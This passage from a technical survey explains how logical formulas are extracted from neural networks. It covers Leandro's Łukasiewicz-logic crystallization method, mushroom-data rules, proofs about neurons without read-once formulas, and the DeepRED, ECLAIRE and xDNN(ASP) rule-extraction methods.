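where diag(JᵀJ) keeps only the diagonal of JᵀJ. When μ is small, the algorithm treats the squared error as a quadratic function and jumps to its estimated minimum. When μ is large, it takes short steps downhill. It divides μ by ten after a step that reduces the error and multiplies it by ten after one that does not.

After each step, Leandro applies a smooth function that moves weights closer to whole numbers. The 2009 text misplaces the brackets in its definition, which Leandro printed correctly in 2026. For a weight w between 0 and 1 it simplifies to

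Υₙ(w) = sinⁿ(πw/2).

Negative weights keep their sign, and for weights above 1 in magnitude the function acts only on the fractional part. The exponent n sets the strength and is not the number of negative weights. Leandro used n = 2, which moves a weight of 0.8 to 0.90, then 0.98, then 0.999 with repeated application. A weight of 0.2 moves to 0.10 and on towards 0. In practice, each application alternates with a training step, which can pull the weight back if fitting the data requires it.

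With n = 2, the turning point is 0.5. Leandro found that a higher n speeds up crystallization but makes the network less able to adapt to the data. A higher n also raises the turning point. With n = 4, applying the function repeatedly sends every weight below about 0.77 to 0, which removes connections that ordinary rounding would keep.

The pseudocode in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics* (Leandro, 2018) differs slightly from this. It uses the adjusted weights only to decide whether to accept a step, then stores the unadjusted ones. Both versions describe the final rounding as rounding down, which would turn 0.99 into 0. But both also state that weights near 1 are kept, so the intended rounding must be to the nearest whole number.

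The pruning step applies Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method by Hassibi, Stork and Wolff that uses second derivatives to estimate which weight's removal would increase the error least.

This procedure is not guaranteed to succeed. Leandro calls it a heuristic, and the 2026 paper reports a flaw in the training step. When all weights are close to zero, the entries of diag(JᵀJ) are too, so the term with μ no longer limits the size of the update. In one case the weight vector had a length of about 0.1 and the update a length of about 47. Later crystallization methods replace or omit this training step.

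### Recovering a known formula

Leandro first tested the method on truth tables generated from known formulas. A computer cannot list every value between 0 and 1, but the four connectives never lead out of a set of equally spaced values such as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. With these four values and six variables, a truth table has 4⁶ = 4,096 rows. One of the formulas was

(x₄ ⊗ x₅ ⇒ x₆) ⊗ (x₁ ⊗ x₅ ⇒ x₂) ⊗ (x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⇒ x₃) ⊗ (x₆ ⇒ x₄).

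The trained network matched all 4,096 rows. It had four neurons in its first layer:

| Neuron | Weights of x₁ to x₆ | Bias | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0 | ¬x₄ ⊗ x₆ |
| i₂ | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, −1 | −1 | x₄ ⊗ x₅ ⊗ ¬x₆ |
| i₃ | 1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | x₁ ⊗ x₂ ⊗ ¬x₃ |
| i₄ | −1, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | ¬x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ ¬x₅ |

The next neuron has weights −1, −1, −1 and 1 and bias 0, so it computes ¬i₁ ⊗ ¬i₂ ⊗ ¬i₃ ⊗ i₄. Each of the first three neurons outputs the degree to which one clause is violated, so negating its output gives the clause. For example, ¬i₁ is x₄ ⊕ ¬x₆, which is x₆ ⇒ x₄. Substituting for i₁ to i₄ gives the original formula with its clauses in a different order. The derivation uses only laws that hold for all truth values, so the network and the formula agree for all inputs between 0 and 1, not only on the 4,096 rows.

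A second formula differed from the first by one connective, with ⊕ instead of ⊗ between the clauses x₄ ⊗ x₅ ⇒ x₆ and x₁ ⊗ x₅ ⇒ x₂. Leandro's fixed architecture could not represent it, because the last hidden layer would have needed two neurons. The method returned a close approximation, with a mean error of about 0.002 over the table. The approximation agrees with the second formula whenever all inputs are 0 or 1.

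The cause is that the two joined clauses, ¬x₄ ⊕ ¬x₅ ⊕ x₆ ⊕ ¬x₁ ⊕ ¬x₅ ⊕ x₂, contain ¬x₅ twice, while the recovered formula contains it only once. The repetition would make no difference in Boolean logic, but it does in Łukasiewicz logic. If x₁ = x₄ = 1, x₂ = x₆ = 0 and x₅ = ⅔, the original formula has the value ⅔ and the recovered one ⅓. A neuron with a weight of −2 for x₅ could have represented the joined clauses exactly, but the method allows only weights of −1, 0 and 1.

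Different runs can also return different formulas for the same function. Leandro ran the method repeatedly on the five-valued truth table of min(x, y) and obtained several networks, all equivalent on that table.

The running time rose steeply with the length of the formula. Over six trials each, it averaged about 8 (presumably seconds) for i₁ ⊗ i₃ ⇒ i₆ and about 410 for a formula with four implications, which the method only approximated.

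These tests are favourable to the method because a perfect formula existed, the data contained no noise, and in the 4,096-row example training covered every row of the table. They show that the search can find a formula when one exists.

### Mushroom formulas

For real data, Leandro used the mushroom data set on which Tsukimoto had also tested, this time with all 8,124 mushrooms. Turning each possible characteristic into a yes-or-no input gave 111 inputs, too many for the method to handle comfortably. Leandro therefore used a first round of training to pick out the relevant inputs, and kept seven:

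- A1: the mushroom bruises
- A2: its odour is almond, anise or none
- A3: the stalk surface above the ring is silky
- A4: the ring is evanescent (short-lived)
- A5: the spore print is green
- A6: it grows in clusters
- A7: its habitat is not waste ground

Leandro also added an artificial example for every mushroom, with all seven values halved and the label "poisonous". An edible mushroom with A2 = 1 and A6 = 1 produced a poisonous one with A2 = 0.5 and A6 = 0.5. Leandro reports that training then converged faster and produced fewer unreadable neurons. One likely reason is that halving the inputs of a conjunction with two or more unnegated inputs lowers its output to 0, as the new examples require, while the output of a neuron that copies A2 drops only to 0.5.

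Training stopped once the mean squared error was low enough. With a limit of 0.003, the result was

(A2 ⊗ ¬A5 ⊗ A7) ⊕ (A2 ⊗ A4 ⊗ ¬A7).

This formula classifies a mushroom as edible if it has one of the three odours and either grows away from waste ground and has no green spore print, or grows on waste ground and has an evanescent ring. (Leandro's paraphrase doesn't match the formula, because it mentions black spores and excludes waste ground in both cases.) The formula misclassifies 48 mushrooms, an accuracy of 99.41%. Leandro notes that a known rule is equally accurate with only two conditions, one of the three odours and no green spore print.

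With a limit of 0.002, the formula made 32 errors, which is an accuracy of 99.6%, although the paper prints 99.2%. This formula is longer:

((A4 ⊗ ¬A7) ⊕ A7) ⊗ ((A4 ⊗ ¬A7) ⊕ (A1 ⊗ A2 ⊗ ¬A4) ⊕ (A2 ⊗ ¬A5 ⊗ ¬A6 ⊗ A7)).

The real mushrooms have only 0 and 1 as inputs, so for them we can treat the connectives as Boolean and multiply out after all. This leaves three rules for edible mushrooms:

- A4 and not A7
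- A1, A2 and A7, but not A4
- A2 and A7, but neither A5 nor A6

The first rule does not mention odour at all.

Leandro also gives an error-free description with four rules and 20 conditions in total. All four rules contain A2 and NOT A5, the two conditions of the known rule, so every edible mushroom in the data satisfies the known rule. That rule's 48 errors are therefore all poisonous mushrooms that it accepts, and the remaining conditions only exclude those 48. The classification also shows a misprint in this network. One neuron has four positive and three negative weights, and the paper prints its bias as 3, which would make it a disjunction. The bias has to be −3 to match the printed rule.

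All these figures come from the mushrooms used for training, so they do not measure how well the formulas would classify new ones. For 0/1 inputs, a clipped-identity neuron with whole-number weights and bias outputs only 0 or 1, like a threshold neuron. The formulas for real mushrooms are therefore ordinary Boolean rules of the kind researchers had extracted since the 1980s. Graded truth values mattered for the artificial half-true examples and during training, when the algorithm used the slope of the clipped identity.

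Unlike Tsukimoto's formulas, Leandro's agree exactly with their networks whenever every neuron passes the classification, so any errors come from the network, not the extraction. However, the method cannot explain a network already trained in the usual way, and it may need many training attempts to produce a network that it can convert into a formula. Leandro found that training ended more often in networks with neurons that failed the classification when the required accuracy was stricter.

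## Neurons that match no single connective

Among clipped-identity neurons with weights of −1, 0 or 1, the simplest that Leandro's classification cannot read as a connective is

σ(x₂ + x₃ − x₁),

whose bias of 0 lies between the −1 of a conjunction and the 1 of a disjunction. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics*, calls such neurons "un-representable" and writes that "not all neuron configurations can be translated in formulas". Whether this is true depends on which formulas we allow.

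### Splitting a neuron in two

Leandro approximates these neurons with a rewriting step called rule R, which replaces one neuron with two smaller ones. The inner neuron takes all the inputs except one. The outer neuron takes the remaining input and the inner neuron's output, which has weight 1. The original weights stay the same, the two biases must add up to the original bias, and neither neuron may have a constant output. Repeating the step on the inner neuron eventually gives a chain of two-input neurons, each of which is a connective.

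The two neurons would give the same result as the original if the inner sum always stayed between 0 and 1, because the clipped identity would then pass it on unchanged. Errors arise when the sum falls outside this range and the inner neuron clips it too early.

For our neuron, Leandro lists three splits:

| Inner neuron h | Outer neuron | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x₂ − x₁) | σ(x₃ + h) | x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₂) |
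| σ(x₂ + x₃) | σ(h − x₁) | ¬x₁ ⊗ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) |
| σ(x₂ − x₁ + 1) | σ(x₃ + h − 1) | x₃ ⊗ (¬x₁ ⊕ x₂) |

Leandro's papers print the last formula as x₃ ⊗ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₂). This must be a misprint, because an inner neuron with these weights and bias 1 is a disjunction. The misprinted formula would be wrong on three of the eight combinations of 0/1 inputs, while the correct one is wrong on only one, as are the other two formulas (errors in bold):

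| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | sum | neuron | x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₂) | ¬x₁ ⊗ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) | x₃ ⊗ (¬x₁ ⊕ x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |

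The cut-off causes the error at (1, 0, 1). The inner sum x₂ − x₁ is −1, but the inner neuron outputs 0, so the outer neuron adds 0 to x₃ instead of subtracting 1.

Exchanging x₂ and x₃ gives two more formulas of the same kind. Another split, with inner bias −1 and outer bias 1, gives ¬x₁ ⊕ (x₂ ⊗ x₃), which is wrong only at (0, 0, 0). Leandro's earlier papers exclude this split by requiring that the outer bias not exceed the inner one, but the 2026 version of the rule omits this requirement.

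Leandro also uses rule R as a test, calling a neuron un-representable if the rule leads to at least two non-equivalent networks. The neuron σ(x₃ − x₁ − x₂ + 2) is representable by this test, because its splits give x₃ ⊕ ¬(x₁ ⊗ x₂) and ¬x₂ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊕ x₃), which express the same disjunction.

### Measuring the error

To choose among the candidates, Leandro measures how similar each one is to the neuron. The similarity is

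λ = e^(−d),

where d is the mean absolute difference between the two outputs over a chosen set of inputs. If the outputs always agree, λ is 1. One wrong row in eight gives d = 0.125 and λ ≈ 0.8825, which Leandro prints as 0.883.

Since d cannot exceed 1, λ never falls below e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, even for a formula that is wrong on every row. A formula that is wrong on half the rows still scores 0.61. Leandro correctly equates a λ of 0.883 with an accuracy of 87.5% in one paper, but *Knowledge Extraction and Knowledge Integration Governed by Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) gives 92% for the same example.

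Adding truth values between 0 and 1 does not distinguish the three candidates. In the 2009 paper, Leandro repeats the comparison with increasingly fine sets of truth values and finds that all three formulas have the same similarity each time, between 0.8779 and 0.8818. If we average over all inputs between 0 and 1, the mean difference is again exactly 1/8, so λ is again 0.8825. All three are equally good approximations, and we would need some other reason to prefer one.

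### Counting true literals

Counting literals instead of adding weights makes the cause of the problem easier to see. Suppose a neuron has m inputs, n of them with weight −1 and the others with weight 1, and a whole-number bias b. We assign the literal x to an input with weight 1 and ¬x to an input with weight −1. Since −x equals ¬x − 1, the neuron's sum equals the total value of its literals, minus n, plus b.

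When all inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 if this sum is at least 1. It therefore computes

"at least n − b + 1 of its m literals".

For σ(x₂ + x₃ − x₁), the formula is "at least two of ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃", which is the majority of three literals. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N algorithm expresses this function as a single short rule.

Let k = n − b + 1. The output varies only if k lies between 1 and m, which leaves m possible biases. At k = 1 the neuron is a disjunction, and at k = m it is a conjunction. The other m − 2 biases match neither. With two inputs there are no such biases, so every non-constant two-input neuron is a connective. With three inputs there is one, and with ten there are eight.

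The training procedure does not favour the two convenient biases, so we should expect neurons with many inputs to fail the classification often. Leandro's 2026 experiments fit this expectation. Leandro tested three training methods on six data sets, and only one reported formula, for the third MONKS problem, needed no approximation by rule R.

We can also restate rule R in terms of k. It takes out one literal L and turns "at least k of m" into one of two conditions:

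- L, and at least k − 1 of the others
- L, or at least k of the others

The version with "and" misses inputs where L is false but k of the others are true, while the version with "or" accepts inputs where L is true but too few of the others are. If k = m, the rule allows only the version with "and", because the version with "or" would need m true literals out of m − 1. If k = 1, the rule allows only the version with "or". The allowed version is exact in both cases. For every k in between, both versions are available but wrong. This confirms that Leandro's test identifies the right neurons.

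Leandro's larger example, σ(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₅), has n = 3 and b = 0, so it computes "at least four of ¬x₁, x₂, ¬x₃, x₄ and ¬x₅". Leandro chooses the approximation

x₂ ⊗ x₄ ⊗ ¬x₅ ⊗ (¬x₁ ⊕ ¬x₃).

One of the printed biases has to be 2 instead of 0, or the formula would always be false. The neuron fires on six of the 32 combinations of 0/1 inputs, but the formula gives 0 on three of those six, for example when x₂ is the only false literal. Leandro gives the formula's similarity as 0.9103.

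Another candidate, x₄ ⊗ ¬x₅ ⊗ (x₂ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ ¬x₃)), is also wrong on three rows, so it should score the same. Leandro gives it only 0.5189, which must be a mistake.

We should compare similarities only between formulas measured on the same inputs. The similarity of the chosen formula rises from 0.9103 with two truth values to 0.9399 with ten, and Leandro concludes that the approximation improves. But the similarity of the formula "false" would also rise, from 0.83 with two truth values to 0.92 averaged over the whole interval from 0 to 1. When the inputs take graded values, five literals seldom add up to more than 3, so the neuron usually outputs 0 and almost any formula that is usually 0 agrees with it.

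### Why each input cannot occur just once

Rule R never repeats an input, so it produces only read-once formulas, in which each variable occurs exactly once. We can prove that no read-once formula computes the majority of three literals.

Suppose there were such a formula. We move all negations inwards until they apply only to variables, using the laws that turn NOT (x AND y) into NOT x OR NOT y, and NOT (x OR y) into NOT x AND NOT y. This does not change how often each variable occurs. The outermost connective now joins two parts, and since there are three variables, one of the parts is a single literal.

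- If the connective is AND, making this literal false forces the whole formula to be 0.
- If the connective is OR, making this literal true forces the whole formula to be 1.

In both cases one input alone would determine the output. But no single input can determine a majority of three, because the other two can both take the opposite value, so the formula cannot exist.

Allowing XOR would not help. If the outermost connective were XOR, changing the single variable would always change the output, but a majority stays the same when the other two inputs agree.

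With more than three inputs, both parts of the formula can contain several variables, so we need one more step. For "at least k of m" with 1 < k < m, we set k − 2 of the literals to 1 and m − k − 1 to 0. This leaves three literals, and the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. For "at least 10 of 20", we set eight literals to 1 and nine to 0.

If we replace some variables in a read-once formula with constants and simplify, the result is still read-once, since, for example, x AND 1 is x and x AND 0 is 0. A read-once formula for "at least k of m" would therefore give us one for "at least two of three", which we have just ruled out.

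The result extends to Łukasiewicz logic, because its connectives agree with the Boolean ones on the values 0 and 1. If a read-once Łukasiewicz formula matched the neuron on all inputs between 0 and 1, it would also match when every input is 0 or 1, and there it would be a Boolean read-once formula for the same function.

In *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) study this kind of limit for threshold functions in general. They call a formula linear read-once if it is a chain that adds one literal at a time with AND or OR, which is the form Leandro's definition of "representable" requires. Other read-once formulas can branch, like (x OR y) AND (z OR u). But according to earlier work that Lozin and colleagues cite, any threshold function with a read-once formula also has one that is a chain, so allowing branches would not cover any more threshold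 neurons.

The test by Liu and colleagues, which looks for nested formulas by examining the largest weight, therefore fails only when no read-once formula of any shape exists. It fails at the first step for the majority neuron, because one weight alone is not enough to make the neuron fire and the other two are enough without it.

A theorem of Lozin and colleagues gives another way to recognise these neurons. For a function that never turns off when an input turns on, they count the minimal sets of true inputs that activate it and the maximal sets that do not. If the function depends on m variables, the total is at least m + 1, with equality only for linear read-once functions. For "at least k of m", every set of k inputs is a minimal activating set and every set of k − 1 inputs is a maximal inactive one, so the total is C(m, k) + C(m, k − 1) = C(m + 1, k). This equals m + 1 when k is 1 or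 m, and is larger otherwise. For "2 of 3" it is 6 instead of 4, and for "10 of 20" it is 352,716 instead of 21.

Neurons with larger weights can fail for other reasons. Lozin and colleagues list the smallest threshold functions that have no read-once formula. Apart from renaming and negating inputs, there is exactly one for each number of inputs from three upwards. The first is the majority of three, and with four inputs it is

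(x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃ OR x₄)) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

A clipped-identity neuron with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 and bias −2 computes this function on 0/1 inputs. Fixing any one input leaves a function that does have a read-once formula, so fixing inputs never produces a majority of three.

### An exact formula with repeated inputs

Rule R keeps only one of the two ways in which a count can reach k. To include both, we have to use some inputs more than once. "At least two of ¬x₁, x₂ and x₃" holds if ¬x₁ is true together with at least one of x₂ and x₃, or if x₂ and x₃ are both true. In Łukasiewicz logic this becomes

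((x₂ ⊕ x₃) ⊗ ¬x₁) ⊕ (x₂ ⊗ x₃).

This formula equals σ(x₂ + x₃ − x₁) for all inputs between 0 and 1. To check this, let t = x₂ + x₃.

- **If t is at most 1**, x₂ ⊕ x₃ is t and x₂ ⊗ x₃ is 0. The formula gives t ⊗ ¬x₁ = max(0, t + (1 − x₁) − 1) = max(0, t − x₁). The neuron gives the same value, because t − x₁ cannot exceed 1.
- **If t is at least 1**, x₂ ⊕ x₃ is 1 and x₂ ⊗ x₃ is t − 1. Since 1 ⊗ ¬x₁ is 1 − x₁, the formula gives min(1, (1 − x₁) + (t − 1)) = min(1, t − x₁). The neuron again gives the same value, because t − x₁ cannot be negative.

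For example, with x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.7 and x₃ = 0.6, the neuron outputs 0.8. The first part of the formula is 1 ⊗ 0.5 = 0.5 and the second is 0.3, so their sum is also 0.8.

Not every correct Boolean formula carries over in this way. The shortest DNF of the majority function becomes

(¬x₁ ⊗ x₂) ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊗ x₃).

The formula matches the neuron's output for all 0/1 inputs, but for the values just used it gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6 instead of 0.8. If all three inputs are ½, it gives 0 while the neuron outputs ½.

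Another exact formula shows how close rule R came. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, describe a general algorithm that finds an exact formula for any clipped-identity neuron with whole-number weights and bias. Removing x₃ first with their method gives

(x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₂)) ⊗ (¬x₁ ⊕ x₂).

The first bracket is one of Leandro's three approximations. Its only error on 0/1 inputs is at (1, 0, 1), where the second bracket is 0 and corrects the error.

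The claim that "not all neuron configurations can be translated in formulas" is true if a formula may use each input only once, but false for Łukasiewicz logic as a whole, because McNaughton's theorem guarantees that an exact formula exists. In 2009, Leandro concluded from the same three-input neuron that these networks have "more expressive power" than Łukasiewicz logic, which contradicts the theorem. The corresponding passage in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* omits this conclusion. The 2026 paper states McNaughton's theorem but still approximates the un-representable neurons.

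There is a practical reason to avoid repeated inputs, which is that they can make formulas very long. We can build an exact formula for any "at least k of m" neuron by joining both versions of the split:

(L ⊗ "at least k − 1 of the others") ⊕ "at least k of the others".

Here each quoted condition stands for the graded output of the corresponding smaller neuron. If we repeat this step until only conjunctions and disjunctions remain, the formula has C(m + 1, k) − 1 literals. This is 5 for "2 of 3" and 14 for "4 of 5", but 352,715 for "10 of 20". Many of the neurons that Leandro calls un-representable therefore have an exact formula that is too long to be practical to read.

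### A mushroom network with three un-representable neurons

Leandro found a network of this kind in the mushroom experiments. It classifies all the mushrooms correctly, but three of its four neurons match no connective. Neurons i₁, i₂ and i₃ take the same seven yes-or-no features as before, A1 to A7, as inputs, and j₁ combines their outputs.

The weights and biases show what the three neurons compute on 0/1 inputs. Two of them are majorities of three literals, and the other has the same pattern of weights as Leandro's five-input example. Leandro replaced each with the best approximation that rule R produced:

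| Neuron | Condition | Replacement | λ on the mushroom data |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | at least 4 of ¬A1, A2, ¬A3, A4, ¬A6 | ((¬A1 ⊗ A4) ⊕ A2) ⊗ ¬A3 ⊗ ¬A6 | 0.9297 |
| i₃ | at least 2 of A1, A2, ¬A7 | (A1 ⊕ ¬A7) ⊗ A2 | 1.0 |
| j₁ | at least 2 of i₁, ¬i₂, i₃ | (i₁ ⊗ ¬i₂) ⊕ i₃ | 0.9951 |

The formula for the whole network misclassifies 40 of the 8,124 mushrooms, a mean difference of 0.0049. This is consistent with its similarity to the network, which is also 0.9951.

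The similarity for i₁ means that the replacement disagrees with the neuron on about 590 mushrooms. Most of these disagreements do not affect the output, because i₁ has no effect in the replacement for j₁ when i₂ or i₃ is 1. Leandro takes this as a sign that the extracted model is stable.

The similarity of 1.0 for i₃ shows that a replacement can agree with a neuron on a whole data set without being equivalent to it. When A1 is 1 and both A2 and A7 are 0, the neuron outputs 1 and the replacement outputs 0. These values describe a mushroom that bruises, grows on waste ground and smells of something other than almond or anise. The data set evidently contains no such mushroom, so the difference doesn't affect the similarity. The formula might not predict the network's output for such a mushroom.

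*Knowledge Extraction and Knowledge Integration Governed by Łukasiewicz Logics* contains the same weights and the same three replacements, but measures similarity without the mushroom data. The similarity is 0.9387 for i₁ and 0.8781 for both i₃ and j₁. For the whole formula, Leandro reports only 0.7323 in a logic with five truth values. This corresponds to a mean difference of 0.31, about the sum of the mean differences for the three replacements (0.06, 0.13 and 0.13). The errors accumulate over all inputs, although they mostly did not reach the output on the mushroom data.

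The two results for the whole formula are not perfectly comparable, because the papers print different formulas for i₂. One has A4 ⊗ A5 ⊗ ¬A6 and the other has A4 ⊕ A5 ⊕ ¬A7. Only the second matches the printed weights and bias. This problem does not affect i₃, whose weights and replacement are the same in both papers.

None of the 40 errors was unavoidable. Two of the replacements lack only one bracket each. The exact formula for i₃ is

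((A1 ⊕ ¬A7) ⊗ A2) ⊕ (A1 ⊗ ¬A7),

and the exact formula for j₁ is

((i₁ ⊗ ¬i₂) ⊕ i₃) ⊗ (i₁ ⊕ ¬i₂).

If we also use the 14-literal formula for i₁ and substitute the formulas into j₁, we get an exact 39-literal formula for the whole network. Leandro's approximation has 11 literals. For real mushrooms, whose features are all 0 or 1, the three M-of-N conditions in the table and the disjunction for i₂ describe the same network exactly in four lines.

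## Rules layer by layer from deeper networks, 2016 to 2026

We could write down an exact formula for Leandro's mushroom network because it has only four neurons and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1. Most trained networks have many more neurons, fractional weights and several hidden layers. In the thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke found no earlier extraction algorithm that anyone had explicitly tested on such networks, and presented one called DeepRED. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published it in 2016.

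### A decision tree for every condition

DeepRED extends CRED, a method that Sato and Tsukimoto designed in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. It uses the decision-tree program C4.5. Each path through a C4.5 tree is an AND of conditions that compare one number with a threshold, such as "h₁ > 0.4 and h₂ ≤ 0.7", so we can read the tree as a list of rules. DeepRED has five steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the output of every neuron.
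2. For one class, grow a tree that predicts from the last hidden layer's activations whether the output neuron for that class exceeds 0.5.
3. Take each condition in this tree, for example h₁ > 0.4, and label every training example by whether the condition holds. Then grow a tree that predicts this label from the activations one layer earlier.
4. Repeat step 3 until the conditions refer to the network's inputs. Neurons that appear in no tree drop out.
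5. Starting at the output, replace each condition with the rules that describe it and multiply out. After each layer, delete contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Choosing thresholds from the data can avoid some of the rounding errors described earlier. In the example with two identical hidden neurons, where rounding 0.62 up to 1 gave the wrong formula, C4.5 puts the threshold between 0.62 and 0.82 if the training data contain all eight inputs. DeepRED then recovers the correct formula, x₁ AND x₂.

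Other neurons are hard to express in this kind of rule. With real-valued inputs, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 can test whether x is at least y. A tree that compares one input at a time with a constant can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits, and Zilke notes that C4.5 may need a split for every training example. No finite set of such rules can match the neuron exactly, but a very short rule can if its conditions may compare two inputs.

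### How substitution multiplies rules

Suppose a network has three hidden layers, its output has a single rule with two conditions on the third hidden layer, and every condition has three alternative rules in the layer before, each with two conditions. Each time we replace the conditions with these rules, a rule with c conditions becomes 3ᶜ rules, because we must combine every alternative for one condition with every alternative for the others.

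| Conditions refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| third hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| second hidden layer | 9 | 4 |
| first hidden layer | 729 | 8 |
| inputs | 4,782,969 | 16 |

Many combinations are contradictory, like two of the four ANDs in the XOR network, so the actual numbers are smaller, but they can still be too large. Zilke ran 141 extractions on five networks, with limits of 24 hours and about 10 GB of memory. Of these, 65 hit a limit, and all 54 that ran out of memory did so during substitution.

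The hardest network separated handwritten zeros from other digits. It had 784 inputs but only 10 and 5 neurons in its two hidden layers. Four of 21 runs finished, and all four used a pruning step that removes the least important inputs. One produced rules with 120,426 conditions and a fidelity of 94%. C4.5, trained only on the network's inputs and outputs, reached about the same fidelity with eight conditions. In a run without pruning, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, but the time limit expired before Zilke's program finished computing their fidelity.

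DeepRED did much better on a network that Zilke built by hand to test whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. Using 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that also agreed with the network on the other 106, while C4.5 alone did no better than guessing. The result has 128 rules with eight conditions each. No DNF can be shorter, because changing any one input changes the output, so every rule must mention all eight.

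A nested formula needs only 64 literals instead of 1,024. The network combines the inputs in pairs with XOR, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The nested formula follows the same steps by substituting (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y) into itself without multiplying out. Zilke suggests that keeping the formula nested could also show what the hidden neurons do, but leaves this to future work.

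Changing the network can make extraction easier too. In *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, González (2017) trained networks on known Boolean functions and tried to recover those functions as DNF. Removing connections helped significantly, as did retraining that pushed activations towards their highest or lowest values.

### One tree for each whole rule

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the multiplication by replacing a whole rule at once. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, treats each hidden layer separately:

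1. Learn rules that predict the network's answer from this layer's activations. The experiments use C5.0, the successor to C4.5.
2. For each rule, mark the training examples that satisfy all its conditions together.
3. Learn rules that predict this mark directly from the network's inputs. Keep the rules that predict "true" and give them the class of the original rule.

The final list contains the rules from all layers, and a majority vote settles any disagreement between them. Suppose a layer has two rules, one with two conditions and one with three, and every tree yields five alternatives. Replacing the conditions one by one gives 5² + 5³ = 150 rules, while ECLAIRE gives 5 + 5 = 10. Extra layers add rules instead of multiplying them. ECLAIRE also avoids a chain of approximations from layer to layer, because it links every hidden layer directly to the inputs.

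With C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of neurons in a layer. DeepRED's running time can grow exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0 and with C5.0 trained only on the network's inputs and outputs. Each entry gives the fidelity on test data, the number of rules and the extraction time, averaged over five runs.

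| Data | Hidden layers | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | C5.0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with irrelevant inputs | 64, 32, 16 | 88.1%, 9,150, 391 s | 91.4%, 87, 4 s | 53.0%, 1, under 1 s |
| Breast cancer, immune markers | 128, 16 | 92.3%, 4,141, 329 s | 94.7%, 48, 61 s | 93.0%, 22, 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 128, 16 | 89.3%, 599, 523 s | 89.4%, 30, 54 s | 89.3%, 13, 17 s |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 64, 32, 16 | 81.0%, 5,143, 708 s | 87.4%, 396, 58 s | 85.4%, 58, 3 s |
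| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 86.4%, 263, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151, 87 s |
| Letters | 128, 64 | 4.1%, 16,203, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219, 473 s | 60.3%, 468, 5 s |

ECLAIRE matches or beats DeepRED's fidelity on every dataset and is always faster. DeepRED produces fewer rules only on MiniBooNE, where the experimenters had to stop its trees from splitting small groups of examples so that it would finish in time. DeepRED's rule counts also vary so much that on XOR their standard deviation, about 16,000, is larger than the mean. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to substitution, which multiplies small differences between trees.

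Both methods compare less well with C5.0 alone. On the four medical and physics problems, C5.0 comes within two percentage points of ECLAIRE, with fewer rules and in less time. On letters, C5.0 does better than ECLAIRE unless ECLAIRE treats the inputs as an additional layer, which raises ECLAIRE's fidelity to 64.7%.

Using the hidden neurons' activations made a large difference only on XOR, where the class depends on whether the first two of ten inputs round to different values. No threshold on a single input helps to separate the classes, so C5.0 finds no useful first split. The hidden neurons have already combined the inputs, and thresholds on their activations do separate the classes.

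Both methods fit trees to the activations that the training examples produce, without translating the network's weights. Two networks with the same activations on those examples would give the same rules, even if they behaved differently on other inputs. Neither method proves that its rules are sound or complete, and ECLAIRE does not assign a formula to any individual neuron.

### Leaving the rules in layers

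*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) avoids the growth by not substituting. The system uses C5.0 to describe each layer in terms of the previous one, much as DeepRED does, and keeps all the rules as one logic program. The program can use "not c" as a condition, which holds when no rule establishes c.

One of their examples is a network that computes the XOR of a and b, with hidden layers of four and two neurons. Only one neuron from each hidden layer appears in the program. If we call them n and m, the six rules are (with rounded thresholds):

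- The output is 0 if m ≤ −0.37.
- The output is 1 if not m ≤ −0.37.
- m ≤ −0.37 if n ≤ 0.22.
- m ≤ −0.37 if n > 0.75.
- n ≤ 0.22 if a and b are both 0.
- n > 0.75 if a and b are both 1.

The neuron n has two useful thresholds. The condition n > 0.22 means "a or b", and n > 0.75 means "a and b". XOR is true when the first condition holds and the second does not. A method that gave each neuron a single threshold would lose one of these conditions.

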